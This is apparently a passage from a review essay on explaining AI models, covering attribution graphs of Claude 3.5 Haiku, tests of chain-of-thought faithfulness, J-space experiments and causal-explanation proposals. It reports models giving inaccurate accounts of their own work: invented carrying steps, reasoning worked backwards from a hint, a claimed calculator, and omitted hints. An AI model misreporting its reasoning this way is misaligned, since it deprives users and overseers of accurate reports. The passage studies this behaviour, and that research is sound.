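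Even without such an added neuron, real models have directions that distinguish inputs but aren't used for the task. Sutter and colleagues report finding such parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

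The price task might be open to the same mistake. Alpaca could have one direction that varies with whether the price is above the lower bound, and another that encodes its decision on whether the price is in range. A learned coordinate that links the two could change the answer much as the left-boundary algorithm predicts, even if Alpaca doesn't use the first direction to reach its decision. The checks on new prompts might not reveal this, because both directions could carry over to new price ranges and answer words. Erasing the first direction, as Elazar and colleagues did with grammatical properties in BERT, would be a useful test. Accuracy should fall if Alpaca relies on that direction, unless other parts of the network take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

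## Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku: the model's own account against its mechanism

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Unlike the researchers who studied GPT-2 and Alpaca, they asked the model to explain itself. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

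Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation inside the model and found that it uses two parallel paths instead of this school method. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't need to carry, because the estimate settles the tens digit.

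Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced 95 both in the conversation and when given the sum alone, and found that it used the same parts each time. The model's account is partly right, since one path does combine a 6 with a 9. But they found nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1 or adding the tens digits. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers correct, so nothing in this process makes its explanations match its method.

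### How to draw an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind this finding. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token.

Single neurons make poor building blocks for such a diagram because most of them respond to many unrelated things. A likely reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over several. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using units called features. Let x^ℓ be the numbers that represent a token at layer ℓ, and y^ℓ the output of the MLP there. The features' activations a^ℓ and the imitation ŷ^ℓ are

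a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ) and ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k.

JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero. Training finds the matrices W by minimising the squared difference between ŷ and y plus a penalty on active features. The penalty makes the features sparse, meaning that few are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on any one token. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading the texts that activate it.

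Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model that is rather inaccurate. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt they study. They add back the difference between y and ŷ as an error term and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly.

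With attention fixed, the direct effects of features on one another are linear. The edge from feature s to a later feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t},

where w is the weight between them. If s has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to the input of t, and the whole input of t is the sum of its incoming edges. A short prompt can still produce millions of edges. A program therefore prunes the graph, typically removing nine-tenths of its nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour it explains. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

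The graph for 36 + 59 contains a "lookup table" feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such a step. A feature's input before the threshold is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If f(x, y) is that input for x + y, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each digit contributes separately to the feature's input, the inputs for these two pairs add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single feature can detect a sum in one step. The model first has to recognise particular pairs of digits, and later features combine the pairs that have the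 same sum.

### Suppressing the 6

An attribution graph describes the corrected replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues changed feature activations in Claude itself and recorded the output, a technique closely related to activation patching. In the experiments below, they set a group of features to the negative of their usual values.

| Suppressed features | Result for 36 + 59 |
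|---|---|
| The first number ends in 6 | The model answers 98 |
| The second number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| The rough size of either number | The estimate weakens, but the last-digit path is unaffected |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | The answer spreads over a range of about 5 |
| The sum ends in 95 | The answer spreads over a wider range |

The answer 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

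These two answers also cannot show that the model doesn't carry, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 both carry a 1, just as 6 + 9 does. Suppressing the last digits left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, which is better evidence because the tens digit depends on them in the school method. A sharper test would be to swap in the feature for numbers ending in 2 and 3. Their sum also ends in 5 but leaves nothing to carry, so the answer should fall to 85 if the model carries and stay at 95 if it doesn't.

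The lookup feature also affects predictions outside arithmetic problems. It was active on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model correctly predicted the year 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the volume's year is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

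### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the transcoder's reconstruction error, which was 21.7% (normalised) for Haiku. The errors appear in the graph as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs or meaning of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled capitalisation, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not tell what had triggered the refusal.

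A bigger gap is that the method doesn't explain attention. It fixes the attention weights, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. When the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature on option B. It left out how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, which is the main thing to explain. Most of the explanation of the GPT-2 circuit concerned why certain heads attend to "Mary", so this method would have missed most of it.

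A replacement model can also match the original's activations while computing them differently. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. Some of the agreement is automatic, because their technique fixes the values of earlier layers during an experiment. Ameisen and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, such as the answer 98.

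The experiments directly support the claim that Claude uses the two paths. The evidence that it does nothing else is weaker, because a carrying step could in principle be hidden among the errors or in the attention heads.

### Written reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude wrote about carrying after it had answered, so that text cannot have affected its answer of 95. Chain-of-thought reasoning is text that a model writes before its final answer, and reasoning models are language models trained to write a lot of it. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so this text may help produce the answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning is still an output-based explanation, because a reader sees only what the model wrote.

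Reasoning text that comes before an answer does not necessarily cause it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by changing the reasoning of Claude models. They cut the text short, added mistakes to its steps, or paraphrased it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut short, the missing steps were not necessary for that answer. A correct answer after an inserted mistake is harder to interpret, since the model may have relied on the step and corrected it without saying so.

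Some evidence suggests that the steps a model writes out help it reach its answer. In a 2026 experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal states that the model uses for unspoken reasoning. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this to mean that the written steps hold information the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

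### Adding a hint

A model's stated reasoning can affect its answer and still omit other influences. To find such omissions, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts in a 2023 study and checked whether the stated reasons mentioned the bias. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, they showed that a model can write reasoning to justify an answer that it took from a superficial cue in the prompt.

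Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They inserted hints into the prompts and counted how often the models' outputs mentioned using them.

Reading the reasoning alone could not reveal such an omission, because a text that argues for answer C looks the same whether the argument led the model to C or the model chose C because of the hint. Adding the hint is an intervention on the prompt that leaves the question unchanged. If the model then answers C far more often, the hint caused the difference, and a complete explanation has to include it. An auditor could test a lender's language model in the same way, by changing an applicant's postcode and, if the decision changes, checking whether the stated reasons mention the postcode.

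The test can err in both directions. A model that chooses its words partly at random will sometimes switch answers by chance, and then it has no influence to report. A model that mentions the hint may still leave out influences that the testers didn't add. *Lie to Me* cites research showing that models can appear faithful in such tests while their reasoning omits key factors.

Models differ greatly in how often they mention such an influence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested this by adding cues to questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. All three reasoning models described the cues' influence much more often than the ordinary models, which included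 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper also found some evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses, makes explanations less faithful.

Another study of DeepSeek-R1, by Cornish and Rogers, used 445 logic puzzles. *Lie to Me* reports that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, and takes this as a sign that faithfulness depends on whether the hint seems good or bad. Alternatively, many helpful hints may have pointed to answers the model would have reached anyway. Leaving out a hint that didn't affect the answer would not be unfaithful, so it matters whether researchers count only the cases where the answer changed.

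*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question swaps the rivers, it probably has some preference for "yes" that it doesn't mention in either argument. The study found reasoning models more faithful than others on such tests, but not entirely faithful.

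All these tests compare inputs with outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites the objection that they measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. That is true, but an omitted hint still shows that an explanation is incomplete, whatever happened inside the model.

### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiplying the result by 5. As a hint, they told it that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In an attribution graph of the response, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer, 4, by the 5 in the next step. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely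 to write 0.8.

When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. On another problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model found the square root of 64 and got the right result whatever answer they suggested. Changing the hint was enough to show which of the two chains of reasoning depended on it. The graph also showed where the hint entered the calculation and what the model did with it, but not why the model used it, because that depends on attention, which the graph does not explain.

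In a version of the cosine problem without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues note that the method could have missed one. They also had a good idea of what they would find when they chose all three problems, so the results don't show how well the method detects unfaithful reasoning that nobody suspects.

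### What a model can put into words

Hint tests show that self-explanations can leave things out, but not which of its internal states a model is able to describe. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated this at Anthropic, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the numbers h at layer ℓ would change the numbers at the final layer:

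J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].

The average covers all token positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an internal state by J_ℓ and applying the model's normal last step gives a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts picks out states that generally make the model likely to produce a word, rather than those that do so only in a particular context.

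Each word corresponds to a direction in the model's internal states, and Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. They split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then tried to change the answer to a different item by swapping either the inside or the outside part. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the outside part.

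Other experiments compared tasks that need the same information. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". With other passages, they changed the direction for a line's character count from the forties to the sixties.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
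| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | yes | yes |
| Give the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length in words | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | breaks at about the right place | breaks at the same place |

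The model tracks line length when it decides where to break a line, but numbers appeared in the J-space only when a question required them, not during line breaking. Changing the value the model reports leaves the breaks where they were, so a model can report the right length without describing how it places its line breaks. The results come from eight passages for language and eleven for line length.

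Self-reports can still be accurate about some internal states. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that they might have planted a thought in it and asked what it detected. When they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it named that word in most trials. It did not write the word elsewhere in its reply, so the added direction had not simply made it repeat the word. Adding the part of a concept outside the J-space rarely had this effect. However, when they planted nothing but began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which was already prominent in the J-space. The word therefore matched the model's internal state, even though nobody had planted it.

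The J-space predictably affects what a model reports, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. Less obviously, it also plays a role in unspoken reasoning. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A model therefore sometimes reasons with the same states that it can put into words. According to Anthropic, fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts don't involve the J-space.

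Most of this evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) provide an outside commentary in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and say that the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions. The lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single token. It also does not show how concepts relate to one another, and some of its word lists make no sense to a reader.

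When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the J-space one after another, so a model might well be able to report such intermediate results correctly. But when Gurnee and colleagues swapped number words in questions about small numbers, the answers often did not change. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens may not capture how it represents them. The first possibility could help explain why Haiku described carrying a 1 when it had matched a last digit to an estimate.

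## Surveys since 2018 and the proposal to base the field on causal models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 conflicts with the attribution graph for that sum on whether the model carried a 1. Dozens of surveys cover how such different kinds of explanation relate to each other. They differ on where explaining a model's outputs ends and explaining its mechanism begins, and some barely distinguish the two.

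### Where the surveys put the line

In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Leilani Gilpin and colleagues explicitly distinguished explanations of a network's processing, which address why a particular input led to a particular output, from explanations of its representations, which describe the information it contains. They compared the first to tracing a program as it runs and the second to inspecting its data structures. They classified LIME as explaining processing, although it traces nothing inside the model and only fits a new model to the original model's outputs.

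In *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by the problem they solve. A method may imitate a whole model with a readable one, explain a single outcome, inspect some property of a model, or build a readable model from the start. The inspection group includes both methods that show what activates a neuron and plots of how the output responds to one input.

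*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), by Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada, classifies explanation methods by whether they are post-hoc, whether they cover one prediction or the whole model, and whether they work on every model or only one type. A method that works on every model can use only inputs and outputs, so this last distinction nearly matches the one between output-based and causal explanations. But a method for one type of model need not describe a mechanism. Grad-CAM, for example, uses a network's activations and gradients but produces only a heatmap of the input.

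In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues separated readable models from post-hoc methods and sorted the post-hoc methods largely by form, such as text, pictures, examples, simplified models and feature scores. Under this scheme, Haiku's paragraph about carrying the 1 is a text explanation, regardless of what happened inside the network. By 2022 there were enough schemes for Timo Speith to survey them in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. He found that some sort methods by how they work, some by the kind of result they produce and some by general concepts such as scope, while others mix these approaches. He suggested a combined taxonomy, a database of methods or a decision tree for choosing a method.

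In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, apparently written around 2018, Sheh and Monteath (2026) call an explanation introspective if it comes from the process that produced the decision and keeps that process's meaning. Otherwise they call it a post-hoc rationalisation, though a user may be unable to tell the difference. By this standard Haiku's explanation was a rationalisation, even though the same network wrote both the answer and the explanation. Sheh and Monteath admit that a printout of every weight and activation would count as introspective but would not help anyone.

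By 2025 mechanistic interpretability had its own surveys. Barez and colleagues mention one by Rai and colleagues on methods for language models and one by Shu and colleagues on sparse autoencoders. In their own survey, they count an analysis as mechanistic only if it works with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. Probing therefore doesn't qualify unless researchers also change the activations the probe reads and measure the effect.

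Barez and colleagues also place the families of methods on a single scale from correlational to causal, with behavioural tests at one end and mechanistic analysis at the other. This is less convincing, because it merges the question of whether a method establishes a causal claim with the question of whether it examines the network's internals. ReX establishes a causal claim about a network using only the labels it outputs, whereas a probe examines the internals without establishing a causal claim. Barez and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that removing highlighted pixels can test a causal claim.

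*Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sorts causal methods by the variables they refer to. Internally causal methods measure the direct effect of a model's input features on its output, while externally causal methods measure the indirect effect of real-world concepts. The LIBERTy benchmark, for example, measures an indirect effect when it changes an applicant's gender and rewrites the CV. "Internally" refers to the model's input features, not its neurons, so methods of both kinds can be output-based.

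### Many methods and few definitions

To choose which methods to score against the AI Act, Sovrano and colleagues collected 30 surveys published since 2022, which together cover more than 100 algorithms. About 82% of these appear in fewer than five of the surveys and 91% in fewer than ten, so surveyors agree on only a small core. The search required most surveys to have at least ten citations. It covered only post-hoc methods that work on many types of model, so the count leaves out circuits and readable models.

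Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

| What the paper does | Share of 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Claims to test faithfulness | 56% |
| Emphasises theory | about 20% |
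| Proposes a new way to evaluate explanations | about 17% |
| Defines its explanatory goal formally | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

The small percentages are uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%), which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Even a 12% error rate is as large as the share of papers that Gemini credited with a formal definition, so the real share could be well above or below 11%. Such errors would not easily explain the gap between 77% and 11%, however.

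The methods covered in research differ from those used in practice. Of the papers, 31% were about concept-based explanations (including sparse autoencoders), 19% about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% about feature attribution and heatmaps. But of the 34 researchers and practitioners polled, 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project, in 16 versions. Respondents mainly chose methods that were easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind the method, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

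The respondents' most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust, each named by 58.8%. Only 8.8% named complying with regulations. Someone who uses feature attribution to learn about patterns in data is drawing conclusions about the world from a description of a model. Those conclusions can be interpreted causally only under strict conditions like those Cheng and colleagues set out.

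### Three relations between causality and explanation

Carloni and colleagues searched four databases for peer-reviewed papers that mention both causality and explainable AI, and reviewed the 51 that met their criteria. They found three views of how the two are related:

- **Causality as a criticism.** Existing methods are unsound because they report associations.
- **Explanation as a route to causes.** Explaining a model can suggest causal hypotheses for scientists to test.
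- **Causality as a foundation.** Good explanations need causal tools or a causal model.

Only three papers explicitly treat explanation as a way to find causes. One of them, by Zednik and Boelsen, compares a bank with a medical study. If a model predicts a lower risk of diabetes for a patient who weighs less, losing weight may or may not protect him, because the model only approximates his biology. The prediction is a reason to run an experiment. They argue that a counterfactual explanation is a perfect guide for a bank's customer, because the bank's model makes the decision rather than just describing it. This claim is too strong, since the refused applicant's counterfactual explanation gave her a target income of $100,000, when $85,000 would have been enough if her savings grew with her pay.

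Some papers that treat causality as a foundation borrow measures from causal theory. Suppose that someone turned on a sprinkler (X = 1) and the garden got wet (Y = 1). The probability of necessity is

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1),

the chance that the garden would have stayed dry without the sprinkler. It is low if it also rained. The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), concerns a day when the sprinkler was off and the garden dry, and gives the chance that turning it on would have wetted the garden. Watson and colleagues used these measures to describe feature attribution and counterfactual explanations in the same terms. In their framework, the value function v(S) behind Shapley values is a probability of sufficiency.

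Other papers go further and hold that a causal model of a system already explains it. Carloni and colleagues prefer the view that causality is a foundation for the field, but admit that its claims rest on strong assumptions that often cannot be tested. They also note that a causal graph with hundreds of variables would be as hard to read as a decision tree with hundreds of nodes. Not all the papers they reviewed agree that explanations should be causal. In one pilot study, participants liked causal explanations best when they came as a chart and least when they came as text.

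### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi defends the strongest version of this view. He thinks that the true causal model of the system would settle the field's disagreements about methods, and that researchers disagree because they have not looked for it. He reduces the demand for explanations to six questions and assigns them to the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

| Question | Level | Methods he places here |
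|---|---|---|
| 1. What explains how the data are distributed? | association | clustering, maps of the data |
| 2. What underlying factors generate the data? | association | models of how the data arise |
| 3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | intervention | LIME, SHAP, heatmaps |
| 4. How do the model's internal mechanisms work? | intervention | readable models, mechanistic interpretability |
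| 5. Why did the model make this decision? | counterfactual | concept-based methods |
| 6. Why would the decision differ for another input? | counterfactual | counterfactual explanations |

His table of methods is looser than this suggests, since he assigns methods to pairs of questions and not to single ones. He then defines an answer as accurate and complete if it coincides exactly with what the true structural causal model M predicts. Two theorems follow:

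- **Sufficiency.** Someone with full access to M can answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided that the model has no causal loops, no unmeasured confounders and well-defined outside factors.
- **Necessity.** If another model M̂ differs from M in even one equation, or in the distribution of its outside factors, it gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the six questions.

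The proof of sufficiency takes the questions in order, showing that the equations and the distribution of the outside factors together determine how the data are distributed, what every intervention would do and what would have happened to any individual. For the loan applicant, M would contain the savings equation, the bank's rule and the 2.5 that other factors contribute to her balance, so she could calculate the result of any pay rise.

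### How much the premises assume

Pearl's theory shows that a structural causal model determines the answers at all three levels. Karimi's theorem adds that these answers are the correct explanations, but that addition is true by definition, because he defines a correct explanation as one that agrees with M.

The definition also does not require that anyone can understand the answer. Haiku's weights determine the exact answers to questions 3 and 4, but nobody can read them, and Karimi says that a perfect causal model of pixels would not help people until someone translated it into concepts they use. So the true model is enough for accuracy in his sense, but not for an explanation that a person can follow.

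The necessity theorem rests on a further assumption, that the six questions tell any two models apart. Let Q(M) be the answer that M gives to question Q. The argument then has two premises:

1. An answer to Q is correct only if it equals Q(M).
2. If M̂ ≠ M, then Q(M̂) ≠ Q(M) for at least one of the six questions.

It follows that M̂ gets at least one question wrong. The second premise is the one that needs defending, and Karimi defends it for causal graphs that fit the same observations. Such graphs differ in the direction of at least one arrow, and an intervention at that arrow will have different results.

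But two different models can give the same answer for every observation, intervention and counterfactual. In the loan example, the balance is 0.3 × income plus other factors, which average 3 with a standard deviation of 8. We could also write this as 0.3 × income + 3 + 8Z, where Z averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. This changes the equation and the distribution of the outside factor, but not the answers. The assumption holds only if we exclude such pairs, or if we count a change of units as a wrong answer to question 2.

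The theorem is also weaker than its name suggests. It shows only that a wrong model fails on at least one question, which may not be the one somebody asked. For example, a researcher who resubmits the applicant's form with a balance of $30,000 learns exactly how the bank's model responds, even if her savings equation is wrong.

Karimi tries to close this gap in an appendix, where he argues that none of the six questions can be answered without causal information. For question 3, he says that observational data alone cannot rule out confounding or the possibility that the output causes the input. This is a serious problem for someone studying borrowers, but not for the researcher with the form, who sets the inputs herself. Her intervention gives her causal information, but she doesn't need the true model of everything that produced the data.

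Partial knowledge can be enough even for questions about the world. The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* presents a way to calculate approximate bounds on counterfactual answers when experts can specify only part of the causal model. In the loan example, the applicant might know only that she would save between 20% and 40% of any pay rise. If her income rose from 75 to 90, her balance would end up between 28 and 31 and her score between 230 and 245. She needs 225, so the rise is enough in every case, even though this range is not an accurate and complete answer by Karimi's definition.

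### An ideal for explanations

Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity and describes the theorems as a normative ideal. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the most probable label given the true probabilities and so has the lowest possible average error. Nobody has this classifier in practice, but it defines the target for every other classifier. He argues that the true causal model should likewise be the target for explanation methods, and that without one the field will keep producing methods that nobody can compare.

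The comparison works as a definition but not as a measure of progress. Developers can rank two classifiers by counting their errors on new cases, without knowing the optimal one, but they can't rank two causal models of income and savings this way if both fit the records equally well. Experiments would distinguish many such pairs, but not the two worlds in which people's savings respond differently to a pay rise while every group's results stay the same. The ideal is most useful where researchers write the causal model themselves, as in LIBERTy, which could therefore measure how far each explanation was from the right answer.

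Karimi accepts that his proposal replaces one hard problem with another. Causal discovery, which tries to infer causal structure from data, usually requires that no common cause is missing and that independences in the data reflect the causal structure rather than coincidence. Even then, it often returns a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. The number of candidate graphs also grows extremely fast with the number of variables. The seven variables in the simulated loan problem allow more than a billion graphs without loops.

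One of his illustrations overstates the difficulty by saying that X and Y can show similar associations whether a third variable Z causes both, lies on a path between them, or is an effect of both. If Z is an effect of both, X and Y are unrelated unless something else connects them or the analyst looks only at cases with certain values of Z. This difference is one of the few clues to causal direction in observational data, and the PC algorithm relies on it.

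Given these obstacles, Karimi recommends approximate models that experts and users correct as they go, with checks on how much the explanations change when the model changes slightly. He says that how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on its purpose, so he accepts associations for detecting biases. His best argument for going beyond associations is that when circumstances change, usually only one causal mechanism changes and the others continue as before. If a hospital began sending pneumonia patients with asthma home, its admission rule would be different, but the effect of intensive care on lungs would not. A model with separate equations for the two could still make useful predictions, whereas the pneumonia model had merged them into one asthma term.

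Some of his concessions weaken his claim of necessity. In an appendix he says that structural causal models are not the only workable framework, and that his main point is that questions about explanation are causal. He also reports the objection that people reason about objects and forces in ways that are hard to express in such models, such as when they ask what would have happened if an object had not been there. The six questions also leave out mathematical reasons, such as why three different learning methods all found the same asthma pattern. The claim that many of the questions people ask are causal still holds, but it is much weaker than the claim that only the true model can answer them.

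### Explanations as guides to action

Sander Beckers's *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) starts from what people want to do with an explanation. Beckers observed that developers train models to predict observations, while people increasingly use them to predict the results of actions. He argued that an explanation can make up for this mismatch only if it reliably guides action, and that such explanations are causal.

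Beckers defined two kinds of explanation within a causal model: sufficient explanations, which give values that are enough to produce the outcome, and counterfactual explanations, which give a change that would have produced a different one. He argued that each is useful in different circumstances. Under the bank's rule, for example, a balance of $45,000 earns 225 points by itself, so it is sufficient for approval at any income. Knowing this helps someone who plans to leave her job before applying. It doesn't help the refused applicant if she can't save that much, but she can use the counterfactual explanation that a balance of $30,000 would have been enough with her present income.

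Beckers also built a definition of actual causation entirely from explanations that guide action, and applied it to fairness, where it matters whether a protected characteristic caused a decision and by which path. His approach and Karimi's both require a causal model, but the standards for that model differ. An explanation that guides action has to be right about the actions someone is considering, but the model behind it can be wrong about something else, as with the range for the applicant's pay rise.

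### Two other proposals from 2026

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, agree with Karimi that the field produces methods faster than it can compare them, but they propose a different remedy. In their view, researchers should first say what an explanation is for, then state the properties it needs, design tests for those properties and plan how people will act on the result. An explanation for debugging and one for an auditor may need different definitions, so there is no single target such as the true causal model. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want researchers to stop developing new methods, and they exempt research that aims to understand networks scientifically.

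They consider the objection that theory usually comes later, as it did in deep learning, where engineers found methods that worked before anyone could say why. They reply that deep learning researchers could measure progress by accuracy on shared tests, while explanation has no such measure, so more methods are likely to add to the confusion. This reply is fair for most of the field, though benchmarks such as CEBaB and MIB now measure progress on a few narrow tasks.

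In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want to abandon post-hoc explanation, at least where it aims to make users trust complex models. Karimi is one of the nearly 50 authors. They agree with Rudin that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the whole model, and conclude that its faithfulness is either poor or unknown. They also cite Hoffman's study of 34 explanation systems, most of which offered users only shallow support. Letting users explore and adapt the system helped understanding most, but few systems allowed it.

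Their alternative has four parts:

- experts who verify a system's outputs and certify its performance;
- a scientific theory of what AI systems can be said to know;
- systems designed for particular groups of users;
- technical study of a model's internals that makes no claims about the world.

Verification here means that qualified experts test predictions against real outcomes and established knowledge, without having to explain how the system works. This could have missed the problem with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, because a test against recorded outcomes would have supported the pattern. Established medical knowledge could have exposed the problem, but only if the experts had thought to look at patients with asthma. Certification also does little to help someone contest a single decision. The bank's model could perform well on average and still have refused the applicant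 because of a mistyped balance. She would discover the error only if the bank told her which figures it had used.
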